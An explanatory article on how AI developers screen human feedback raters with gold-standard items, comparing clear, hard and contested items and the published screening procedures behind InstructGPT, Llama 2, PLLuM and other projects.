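# Screening human feedback raters with gold-standard items and clear-cut safety cases

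## How raters are screened, and what a gold item is

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare the chatbots' replies, and then train the chatbots further on the results. Published sources also call raters labelers, annotators or workers. Many are contractors found through a data vendor or an online work platform. Before paid work begins, candidates often take a short test on items for which the developer already has answers. Some items contain harmful or sensitive text, because spotting such text is part of the job. The best-known test of this kind is the one OpenAI used to choose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

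### How a comparison ends up in a chatbot

Training on human comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model is first trained to continue text in a likely way, which doesn't reliably make it answer questions helpfully or decline to help with a crime. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a three-step remedy. First, raters write good answers to a range of prompts, and the developer trains the language model to imitate those answers. Next, the language model produces several replies to one prompt, raters rank them, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which reply a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers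 more likely.

The reward model gives each reply a single number. Ouyang and colleagues train it so that the gap between two replies' numbers equals the log odds that a rater prefers one reply to the other. If 95 raters in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, the gap should be ln(95/5), or about 2.9 in favour of A. Their raters rank between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons, so one careless ranking can put dozens of doubtful comparisons into the training data.

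As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the raters stop reading and click at random. The share preferring A falls from 95 to 86 in 100 and the gap shrinks to about 1.8, but the reward model still favours the better reply. Now suppose A is correct but dull, B is fluent but wrong, and 70 in 100 attentive raters choose B. The gap becomes about 0.8 in favour of B. The reward model now scores the wrong answer higher, and the last step of training makes such answers more common. Collecting more comparisons makes up for random clicking but does not correct a mistake that most raters share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

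Such an error can easily reach the finished chatbot. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that during reinforcement learning, all the preference information the language model receives passes through the reward model, so any fault in the reward model passes directly to the language model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model, but the raters' mistakes are still in the data. Lambert also stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, so winning a comparison does not show that a reply is good.

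Developers now have AI models as well as people make these comparisons, and Lambert describes the balance between the two in the latest systems as unknown. Frontier developers still use RLHF, and Pan and colleagues name GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models whose training relies on it.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can't judge individual raters by whether the chatbot improves, because the final training mixes data from many sources, human and automatic, and nobody can trace the result back to one rater. Any improvement also appears late. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a smaller contract costing about $500,000. Teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, when most of the raters' work is already done. A set of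 items with known answers lets developers judge raters on the first day.

### Gold items and the ways of using them

A gold item is an item whose correct answer the developer sets in advance and uses to score raters. Say a user asks a chatbot, "In one sentence, how long do I boil an egg to get a soft yolk?" Reply A gives a time in one sentence. Reply B is three paragraphs about the history of breakfast and doesn't include a time. The developer has stored "A is better" as the answer, and a rater who picks B loses a point.

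Developers use gold items at different stages. Before starting paid work, candidates must pass a qualification test. A candidate might see 20 pairs of replies like the pair about the egg, and need 17 right to get the job. Qualification tests can also ask about a candidate's experience or skills (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*), but the tests relevant here consist largely of items with a stored answer.

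Once a rater has started work, the developer can keep testing them with hidden gold items, which are mixed unmarked among the ordinary ones. Suppose a rater has 100 pairs of replies to judge. In pair 63, the user has asked for an email moving a meeting to Tuesday, and one of the two replies moves it to Thursday. The developer already knows the right answer and records whether the rater notices the error. This method depends on raters being unable to tell which items are gold, so Liu and colleagues require gold items to have the same format as the rest of the work.

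With an announced gold item, the developer tells the rater that the item is a test, and often gives feedback afterwards. For example, a banner over the pair of replies might read "Practice check". After the rater has chosen, the screen might explain that reply B was better because reply A included a made-up train that was not in the timetable the user had pasted in. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) call this visible gold in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, and value it because it can teach raters while testing them.

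The instructed check, a cruder device that comes from social surveys, tests whether raters are reading the text by telling them which answer to select. For example, halfway through a long reply about garden sheds, a rater might come across the line "For this item, choose 'much worse', whatever you think of the reply." Anyone who reads the line can pass, even a rater with no idea what makes one reply better than another, whereas a gold item requires at least a little judgment.

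### Clear, hard and contested items

Calling an item gold means only that the developer has settled on an answer. The answer may not be obvious, and it may not exist apart from the developer's decision. Three invented examples from safety work show how much gold items can differ.

In the first item, a user who is angry with a neighbour asks a chatbot for a message to put through the neighbour's door, and the chatbot writes: "I know what time you leave for work. Tomorrow I'll be waiting with a knife." The rater has to decide whether the reply contains a threat of violence. This is a clear item, meaning that nearly every attentive, competent person gives the same answer.

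In the second, a user with a heavy cold asks whether it is all right to take paracetamol tablets along with a hot cold-and-flu drink. The chatbot replies that the two work well together and that the user can take the full daily dose of both. The drink also contains paracetamol, so two full doses add up to far more than the safe daily limit and can damage the liver. A pharmacist would see the problem at once, but a careful rater without that knowledge may well approve the reply because it is polite, relevant and easy to follow. This is a hard item, meaning that it has a correct answer that many attentive raters miss.

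In the third item, a user asks for a joke about the supporters of a political party, and the chatbot describes them turning up to vote on the wrong day and blaming the calendar. The rater has to say whether the reply demeans a group of people. Some raters will see ordinary political teasing and others will see a sneer at people's intelligence, though both may understand the joke well. This is a contested item, meaning that informed people disagree about the correct answer.

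Hard and contested items can look the same in the data, since both may split the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes labelling mistakes from cases where no single preference is correct. One way to tell hard items from contested ones is to give raters more information. If they see the cold remedy's ingredients and daily limit, most should come to agree with the pharmacist, but added facts will not settle the argument about the joke. The distinction is not always this clear, however, because some people will treat a disputed value as a fact the other side has missed.

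Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer contested questions without a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. A split over the joke may therefore come partly from raters with firm, opposite views and partly from raters who had no settled view but had to answer.

A developer can still turn the joke into a gold item by deciding that its policy counts such jokes as demeaning. The score then measures whether a rater applies the developer's policy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles raters might have: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, or deciding with some authority on behalf of the public. In his view, testing raters against the designers' labels is a sign of the first role. He advises against such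 labels when the goal is to learn what the public prefers or to let the public decide, because raters chosen for agreeing with the designers can't do either. The threat doesn't raise this problem, because the designers and almost everyone else would label it the same way.

### Agreement, accuracy and predictive validity

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer as each other or as the researchers. Accuracy is how often a rater gives the correct answer, where one is independently established. The two are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same on clear items. The table applies both measures to the three examples, using invented answers from ten raters. Agreement here is the number of rater pairs, out of 45, in which both raters gave the same answer.

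| Item | Answers from ten raters | Pairs that agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 10 "harmful" | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Medical answer with a dosing error | 1 "harmful", 9 "safe" | 36 of 45 | 10% |
| Political joke | 5 "demeaning", 5 "not demeaning" | 20 of 45 | No established answer |

The medical answer is the troubling case because nine in ten raters are wrong, yet four in five pairs of raters agree, which would pass for good work on many projects. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the correct rater was the poor one. Measuring agreement with the researchers is no safer unless the researchers have checked the dose.

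Screening also needs a measure of predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts performance on the real work. To measure it, a developer compares each rater's test score with their later accuracy on ordinary items for which somebody else has established the answers. If raters with higher scores are also more accurate, the test has predictive validity for that kind of work, though it may have little for another kind. For example, a test full of threats could forecast very well who will catch threats but very badly who will catch a dosing error. Data on later accuracy is often missing. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on gathering preferences from ordinary chatbot users, notes that preference data often has no true label, which leaves agreement as the most readily available measure.

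### Why developers like clear items

Despite the case for testing candidates on dosing errors, developers have good reasons to prefer clear items. Clear items are cheap because, once the answer is stored, a program can mark a thousand candidates by comparing clicks. A hard item needs a pharmacist or another expert to write it and confirm the answer, and the developer needs many such items in many fields. Liu and colleagues propose a way to find clear items automatically, by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model has the highest confidence and having human experts filter the result. The procedure suits its purpose, but it leaves out every pair on which the reward model has low confidence.

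Rejecting a candidate over a clear item is also easy to defend. Someone who saw no threat in the message about the knife has little ground for complaint. But a candidate who failed the item about the political joke can fairly say that the developer rejected them for their opinion, and one who failed the paracetamol item can say that the job advertisement didn't ask for pharmaceutical knowledge.

Clear items are most useful for catching careless work. A candidate who clicks at random on 20 two-way items has about one chance in 776 of getting 17 or more right. Contested items don't help in this way. If thoughtful people divide evenly over the joke, a rater who thinks hard about it and a rater who tosses a coin will each match the stored answer about half the time, so their scores won't show which rater was careful. Liu and colleagues give this as a practical reason for choosing gold items with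 certain answers.

Catching carelessness is a narrower aim than finding good judges, though. Hettiachchi and colleagues advise in their survey that a qualification test should cover the different kinds of question in the real task and be hard enough that nobody can pass without fully understanding the instructions. A test of only obvious threats does not meet that advice if the job also includes medical answers. A developer who relies on clear items therefore needs to know how well a good score on them predicts good judgment on hard ones, and whether raters learn to recognise the test items, taking care over those and hurrying through the rest.

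## Developer records: the InstructGPT screening test

OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) presented the InstructGPT models as the new default in the company's API. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March, with an appendix on how the team chose its raters, about 40 contractors. The appendix records one team's choices at the time and doesn't show how OpenAI selects raters today. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training methods, found no further information on rater selection for GPT-4 or later work.

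### How OpenAI chose raters before InstructGPT

Raters on OpenAI's earlier projects made narrower judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had them pick the best of four short texts, such as four summaries of an online post, and left quality control to a data vendor, Scale AI. Scale asked a few trusted raters to label many items and kept the ones on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items, unmarked, into the work of freelancers and removed freelancers who did badly on them. These hidden gold items were probably clearer than the rest of the work, since trusted raters had agreed on them.

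Much of that work was far from clear-cut. Two researchers picked the same text as best only about 60% of the time, and researchers and hired raters agreed around 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Ziegler and colleagues found that this disagreement made problem raters hard to detect. A rater who kept disagreeing with the researchers might be careless or mind a missing detail more than a clumsy sentence.

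For its next project, OpenAI selected raters more directly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a paid training period in which candidates compared pairs of summaries from a shared set. For some pairs, candidates immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the candidates who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

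InstructGPT's raters would read what customers had typed into the API, some of it unpleasant or controversial. Ouyang and colleagues designed a new test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at identifying potentially harmful replies.

### The four parts of the test

| Part | What the candidate did | How OpenAI judged it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
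| Flagging | Marked which prompts and replies were sensitive | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranking | Ranked several replies to a customer's prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Writing | Wrote replies to sensitive prompts | Average mark from the researchers, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Self-assessment | Named topics or cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | Researchers' judgment | None |

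The flagging part of the test most resembles the qualification tests described earlier, because the researchers had labelled every item in advance. In an invented example, a candidate flags a request for a speech calling for the expulsion of immigrants but not a request for a birthday poem. A flag means only that the text is sensitive, not that the user asked for something forbidden or that the chatbot replied badly.

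The ranking part was a sample of the job. Candidates had detailed instructions, so their scores partly reflected how well they applied OpenAI's idea of a good reply. In Coyne's terms, it tests for raters who will extend the designers' judgment to new cases. A candidate with sound but unusual views about good writing could lose marks without making any mistake.

The writing part had no stored answers. Ouyang and colleagues chose sensitive prompts that needed nuanced answers and marked each candidate's replies themselves. Suppose a user writes that her brother has died of an overdose and asks how to tell his young children. A candidate who refuses to discuss drugs avoids giving offense but doesn't help her. Another might write a warm, practical reply that tells a four-year-old far too much. Recognizing that the prompt is sensitive is easy, and it earns no credit unless the reply is also good.

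OpenAI used the self-assessment to help choose a team that could collectively identify sensitive speech in many areas. If 40 raters each recognise 95% of insults but all miss the same ethnic slur, hiring more people like them won't help. OpenAI could not hire by demographic group for legal reasons, so it asked, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The answers measure confidence, and Ouyang and colleagues describe no check on whether it was justified. The method also could not guarantee a broad team. None of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey identified as Middle Eastern or Indigenous.

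The researchers used anonymised records to look for candidates who did well on all four parts. Because the self-assessment is subjective, they made the final choice subjectively and treated the cutoffs as guides. A candidate with 73% on flagging and excellent written replies could therefore have been selected, and one with 80% on everything could have been rejected. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

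### Sensitive text and harmful text

In the flagging part of OpenAI's test, candidates had to identify sensitive text, which Ouyang and colleagues define as "anything that could elicit strong negative feelings". Their examples include political and judgemental text as well as toxic, sexual and violent text, so the common description of the test as hiring people who recognised plainly harmful text is too simple, even for this part. They don't say that they chose unambiguous items. A death threat is obviously sensitive, but it is less obvious whether a candidate should flag a neutral summary of two parties' tax plans, or a reply telling a user that he was selfish to miss his sister's wedding.

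Flagging sensitive text is also a different skill from judging harm. The chatbot's dangerous paracetamol advice stirs no strong feelings, so a candidate who fully understood the definition could leave it unflagged. Most candidates could see that the joke about party supporters is political and flag it without agreeing on whether it demeans anyone. A good flagging score would therefore be weak evidence of how a rater handles either case.

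Later summaries can also make the test sound more objective than it was. OpenAI measured how well candidates agreed with its own researchers and asked candidates to assess their own abilities, but *Decoding Alignment* describes the aim as a diverse group that can accurately identify sensitive speech.

Only part of the test resembles a clear-cut safety check. Some flagging items may have been as obvious as the message about the knife, but the ranking part covered general quality, and the researchers wanted the writing prompts to be difficult.

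### What a 75% cutoff suggests

The paper includes no statistics on how clear the items were, so we have to infer it, and the cutoffs are the best available evidence. A 75% cutoff is low for clear items. On a flagging test of 20 items like the knife message, a competent candidate with a 95% chance of matching the researchers on each item would get fewer than 15 right about once in 3,000 attempts. The cutoff would exclude people who were guessing or had misunderstood the task, but nearly everyone else would score close to the maximum, so the test could barely distinguish between them (the ceiling effect).

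If OpenAI hoped to separate good candidates from adequate ones, many of its items were probably less clear than the threat. But the cutoff also fits a test of very clear items with a lenient bar, meant only to catch careless candidates, so the cutoff alone isn't enough to tell which kind of test OpenAI used.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, from an earlier OpenAI project, reports that the company's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the most difficult comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and 73% (±4 points) of the subset they studied most closely. The 75% cutoff for the ranking part of the test therefore required InstructGPT candidates to match the researchers about as often as OpenAI's researchers had matched each other on summaries. The comparison is loose because ranking replies to all kinds of prompts is a different task, but it makes it unlikely that most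 ranking items were clear.

Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Perhaps one of them had noticed an invented detail that the other had missed, in which case the items were hard rather than contested. But people can also agree after a discussion because one of them gives way, and we can't tell from the figure which happened.

Flagging has no similar yardstick, and a 75% score on it is even harder to interpret because it depends on how many items were sensitive. If the researchers had marked 25 of 100 items as sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would agree with them on the other 75 and reach the cutoff. Raters marked only 6.9% of the prompts used to train the InstructGPT reward model as sensitive, so someone who never flagged anything would have matched them about 93% of the time. OpenAI presumably put a larger share of sensitive items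 into the test, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report that share or separate missed items from false alarms. That distinction matters for safety work because a rater who misses threats is more dangerous than one who flags too many harmless items.

### The raters who took no test

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters produced no training data. The team wanted to know whether people who hadn't trained InstructGPT would also like its output, but the group also allows the paper's only comparison between screened and unscreened raters. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3 ± 1.3%. Ouyang and colleagues use 95% confidence intervals throughout, and these two don't overlap, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

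The direction of the gap is surprising because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, the screening selected for agreement with the researchers. People who tend to agree with the same researchers should also tend to agree with each other, yet the raters chosen this way agreed less.

The five-point gap still doesn't show that the test made things worse. OpenAI did not assign raters to the two groups at random, and screening was not the only difference between them. The screened raters worked on the main project, under instructions that changed as it went on. Ouyang and colleagues also don't say whether both groups judged the same replies. In the summarisation project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A somewhat easier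 batch of replies could account for the gap.

Even a fair comparison of agreement rates would not show how accurate the raters are. Suppose every item has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater independently gets it right with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. That is about 77% of the time if *p* is 0.87, but also if *p* is 0.13, when 87% of their answers are wrong. Raters are unlikely to be wrong that often across a whole project, but most of them could be wrong on items like the paracetamol reply.

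Better raters can lower agreement. If ten unscreened raters all approve the paracetamol reply, all 45 possible pairs agree, but every rater is wrong. If good screening replaces three of them with people who notice the double dose, only 24 of the 45 pairs agree, but accuracy rises from zero to 30%. Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT, or the screened raters may have been less consistent. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often each group correctly detected harm, which the paper doesn't report for either group.

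The two groups had similar preferences between models, and both strongly favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3, the older model on which it was built. But this comparison is fairly easy to agree on, since OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Groups with the same overall rate can also disagree about individual replies. If each group preferred InstructGPT on 85 prompts out of 100, they could still give opposite verdicts on as many as 30. And if only about 7% of the prompts were sensitive, as in the reward model's training data, even a large difference in how the groups handled them would hardly change the overall rates.

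Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well preferences carry over to new raters. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. The main text of the NeurIPS version omits this experiment.

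A loss of under three points suggests that the reward models had learned mostly shared preferences and few personal quirks. The five groups probably came from the team OpenAI had already selected, since the paper describes them as divisions of "our labelers", so the experiment shows little about what selection achieved. The result is easy to mistake for one about the unscreened raters because the paper discusses both under the same heading.

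### The harm question OpenAI dropped

Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters whether each reply was "potentially harmful". The team later dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which could do damage if a chatbot sent it to a customer but could help someone build a filter for toxic language. Many prompts came from the Playground, a page where customers try out the models, and raters usually couldn't tell how a reply would be used.

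No screening test could have solved this problem. OpenAI had set out to find people who were good at identifying potentially harmful replies, but even an excellent judge can't answer a question without the deciding fact, which here was the customer's purpose. If several such raters gave different answers, it would be because they had guessed differently about that purpose, and a developer who mistook their disagreement for carelessness would be removing the wrong people.

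Raters answered a series of narrower yes-or-no questions instead of the general one. The questions covered whether the reply contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, encouraged self-harm, gave harmful advice or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Some of these are much easier to judge from the text alone. A rater can usually see whether a story contains a stabbing, whatever the customer plans to do with it. The question about harmful advice is still difficult, because the person approving the cold remedy would answer no in good faith. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how accurately raters answered any of these questions, and most of the problems were too rare in the data to show statistically significant differences between models.

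OpenAI's instructions also make it hard to trace the effect of the test in the finished chatbot. While producing training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, an order the team reversed for the final evaluations. So a rater who noticed a dangerous reply during training might still have followed the rules correctly by ranking it first, because it did what the user had asked. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. That behaviour could have come from raters who were bad at spotting harm or, just as easily, from raters who spotted it but followed OpenAI's instructions.

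### What the paper leaves out

Ouyang and colleagues omit most of the figures needed to repeat the test. They don't say how many people took it, how many items it contained or what proportion of candidates passed. They also don't say how many researchers labelled each flagging item or how often those researchers agreed, so a reader can't tell how reliable the labels were. *Llama 2* (2023), by contrast, gives item counts and pass marks for its tests.

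The most serious gap is the lack of any link between test scores and later work, so nobody can calculate the test's predictive validity. Accuracy figures for the people OpenAI hired would not have been enough, because most of them had probably scored above 75% and the low scorers were gone. If the unscreened raters had taken the test and started work whatever their scores, OpenAI could have checked whether low scorers did worse. It could not use its ordinary data for this check because, for cost reasons, most comparisons went to a single rater.

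The nearest evidence in OpenAI's own papers is in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which reports that leaving out the work of raters with poorer agreement rates did not help the reward model. Those raters had already passed the initial training period, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had hired everyone. Leaving them out also meant training on less data. Because the researchers judged the reward model by how well it predicted raters' choices, a mistake common to most raters would have counted as correct.

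In the same project, the majority choice of three raters who judged the same pair of summaries matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Some of the disagreement between raters and researchers was therefore probably the ordinary inconsistency of competent people, which a developer can reduce by collecting more answers for each pair but not by setting a stricter screening test.

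## Developer records: screening tests after InstructGPT

Several later projects published more about their screening than OpenAI did, often with item counts and pass marks. The most detailed account from a large company is in *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on the models it released in July 2023. Meta hired raters to write replies for the chatbot version, Llama 2-Chat, and to compare replies for its reward models.

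### Four tests for Llama 2's raters

Candidates began with a timed language test of about 50 minutes, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to go on to the other two, and an average mark of 4 on those two to pass. The test did not measure whether candidates could spot a threat. But Meta trained the chatbot to imitate replies that its raters had written, so it had good reason to reject poor writers.

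The next test had 42 questions. Some dealt with sensitive topics, some asked candidates to rank answers, and two asked them to write an answer. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written ones. Meta used one pass mark for the sensitive-topic and ranking questions together, whereas OpenAI had set a separate cutoff for each skill. How many sensitive questions a candidate could miss therefore depends on how many there were, which the paper doesn't report. If there were 20 of each kind, a candidate who got every ranking right could miss eight sensitive questions and still reach 80%.

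Meta also defined a right answer differently from OpenAI. It told raters who were writing replies to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic reply, whereas InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first while producing training data. If a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, a rater following OpenAI's order could correctly prefer a reply with working instructions, while a rater following Meta's could correctly prefer one that suggests calling a locksmith. A high score on one company's test is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would do on the other's.

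Meta also tested whether candidates judged replies as its own team did. The test had 31 questions. In some, candidates graded a single reply, and in others they ranked several replies to the same prompt. Team members answered the questions first, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on at least 27 (87%).

That pass mark is high if the questions resembled ordinary comparisons. A candidate who matched Meta's team 73% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had matched each other on summaries, would pass about 5% of the time, while one who matched it 95% of the time would pass about 98% of the time. Meta therefore probably chose questions that were clearer than usual, or wrote guidelines detailed enough to settle them. The description of the test doesn't cover what Meta did with questions its team members disagreed on.

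Finally, candidates wrote replies to at least six of 18 prompts. Meta's staff scored each reply on whether it was good enough to use, and candidates needed an average score above 4. Candidates chose which prompts to answer, so anyone unsure how to answer a question about self-harm, for example, could skip it.

### Ten examples on which four researchers agreed

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), another paper from Meta, describes a much shorter test. In this method, a language model writes instructions that existing web text could answer, and is then trained on the best pairs of instruction and text. The researchers hired people on Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, to compare the finished model's replies with those of other models. These raters produced no training data, so their mistakes could distort the evaluation but not make the model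 worse.

Applicants needed at least 1,000 approved tasks, a 99% approval rate and an address in one of six mainly English-speaking countries. They then took a test of ten examples. To build it, Li and colleagues collected 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a small language model write two replies to each. Four researchers recorded which reply they preferred, or that neither was significantly better. The team chose the ten examples from those on which all four had picked the same reply, and excluded any that were easy to decide or contained random words, so that applicants would have to read closely.

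Requiring a unanimous choice removes most contested items, and excluding easy choices removes the clearest ones, so the remaining items should need some thought but still have an answer that careful readers can reach. Even a unanimous choice can be wrong. In the paper's example of the test screen, a user asks for the best species of moss for a rock garden in the American Midwest. One answer discusses winter cold and acidic soil, and the other asks the user to be more specific because there are 12,000 species. Neither names a species. The second also wrongly says that moss isn't a plant. A rater who knows some botany might mark that answer down for an error that the researchers had overlooked.

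Applicants had to agree with the researchers more than 85% of the time, earning half a point whenever they chose "neither". With ten examples, they could make one wrong choice or answer "neither" twice. They also had to explain their choices in writing, and the researchers rejected people whose reasons made no sense. A few applicants may pass a test this short by luck, and requiring written reasons makes that harder.

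Li and colleagues chose 29 people from a pool of 1,000 applicants. This low acceptance rate suggests a strict process, which can turn away good judges as well as bad ones. Raters had to justify their choices during screening, but comments were optional once they started work. Some may have read less carefully when they no longer had to defend their answers.

### Attention tests for a project without right answers

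Agreement with researchers is a poor test of raters when the goal is to learn how people differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, faced this problem when they built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose among four replies. They were told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, so two raters could choose different replies and both be doing the job well.

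The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested attention instead. Every rater completed ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns, and attention tests made up 9.4% of all training tasks. In an attention test, only one reply is related to the prompt. For example, the user asks for an essay for a high school science project, and one reply is an essay while the others are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters have to do slightly more here than in an instructed check, but they could pass hundreds of such items without showing that they can compare two sensible essays.

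Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests. This rule may have been more lenient than it sounds, because at a rate of 9.4%, ten tasks contain about one attention test on average. Many raters could not have failed two unless they did extra training tasks or received more than their share of tests. The researchers also divided raters into groups of 500, each from one country and language, and let a group start the main work only after its members had together passed at least 85% of their attention tests. A group could reach that figure even if some members were very careless.

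Raters also had to explain their choices in writing, for every turn during training and for 28% of their choices afterwards. Auditors graded a random sample of the training explanations, and a group could move on only if at least 85% were of medium or high quality. During the main work, the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI tools. They removed more than 350 raters in total for failing multiple quality or performance checks, but didn't report how many of these had failed attention tests.

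An explanation shows more about a rater's thinking than a click does, but it also tests their writing. Raters in every country had to write in English so that the vendor could audit them, even if they were judging replies in Hindi or Italian. An Italian rater with good reasons but weak English might have received a low grade. The procedure has little bearing on safety work, because the researchers told the model that wrote the ready-made prompts to avoid hate speech, physical health and other risky subjects.

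### Feedback and specialist raters in PLLuM

Polish researchers combined testing with teaching. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how six institutions built a family of Polish language models. About 40% of the raters already worked on the project, and a contractor supplied the rest. Outside applicants scored replies from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, safety, fairness and language quality, corrected faulty replies and wrote better ones. The project received 70 applications and chose people for their consistency with gold-standard scores, the clarity of their reasons and their knowledge of the subject.

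All raters, including the project's own staff, then rated and ranked 100 samples with gold labels. They received individual reports on their errors and discussed the guidelines and unusual cases as a group. Only those whose agreement with the experts' labels met the project's threshold could continue. Kocoń and colleagues don't state the threshold or make clear whether the deciding score came before or after the feedback. A score from before the feedback would measure raters' existing judgment, while a later one would show what they had learned, provided the items were new. Raters who saw the same 100 samples again might remember the answers.

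The project did not rely on this pilot alone for its most sensitive material. Prompts with harmful, toxic or adversarial content went only to raters at NASK, one of the six institutions, who had extra training in ethics and safety. Outside raters handled neutral prompts. This split protected them from distressing text and gave difficult cases to people who knew more about the legal and social background. The project also didn't have to assume that raters who did well on general items could judge dangerous ones. But the paper describes no separate exam for the NASK raters, so it doesn't show how much better they were.

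Outside raters could discard items that needed specialist knowledge they lacked. This helps only when raters realise that they lack it. A rater who misses the double dose of paracetamol would see no reason to discard that reply.

### Gold standards for value dilemmas

*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) set stricter formal requirements for raters than any of these projects. The raters helped build a benchmark, a set of questions for evaluating language models, from 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer whose products have poisoned the local water wants to sell something safer, but his father calls this a betrayal of family tradition and his competitors threaten to drive him out of business.

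Candidates needed at least a master's degree and "no obvious value biases", though the paper doesn't explain how the team checked for these. They had to score 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test, then label 50 samples with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against a gold standard. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the candidate matches the gold standard, and *p*ₑ is the share they would match by chance, given how often each label appears in the candidate's answers and in the gold standard. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

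Using kappa corrects one weakness in OpenAI's flagging test. A candidate who reached the 75% cutoff by flagging nothing would have a kappa of zero, because chance agreement would also be 75%. A kappa above 0.75 is also much harder to reach than 75% agreement. If there were two labels, each used half the time, a candidate would need to match the gold standard on at least 44 of the 50 samples.

In their ordinary work, raters judged whether a scenario was clear and close to daily life, and whether the possible actions were reasonable and fitted the question. They didn't have to choose the right action for the pesticide dealer. The test may have required the same judgments, which would explain how it could have a gold standard even though dilemmas are contested almost by definition. People with opposite moral views could then both pass it. A high score would show that they could recognise a well-made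 dilemma, but not that they could resolve one well.

Candidates who passed selection could then practise repeatedly in training until their answers were consistent enough. They then took a closed-book exam on 50 samples, which again required a kappa of at least 0.75. Repeated practice can improve judgment, but it can also teach people to predict the experts' answers. The exam distinguishes these effects only if it includes kinds of cases that candidates haven't practised, and Hao and colleagues don't say whether it did.

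### The procedures compared

The table covers the parts of each procedure that tested judgment, leaving out separate writing and theory tests.

| Procedure | Item type | Number of items | Who set the answers | Pass mark | Retakes allowed | Scores checked against later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, sensitive topics and ranking | Sensitive topics, rankings, two written answers | 42 | Meta's team | 80% agreement; 4 out of 5 for writing | Not reported | Not reported |
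| *Llama 2*, quality standards | Grades and rankings of replies | 31 | Several team members | More than 26 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Pairs of replies, chosen to need close reading | 10 | Four researchers, unanimously | Over 85%, plus sensible written reasons | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sets with only one relevant reply | 9.4% of training tasks | Not reported | Fewer than two failures | Not reported | Not reported |
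| Kocoń and colleagues | Ratings and rankings | 100 | Experts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
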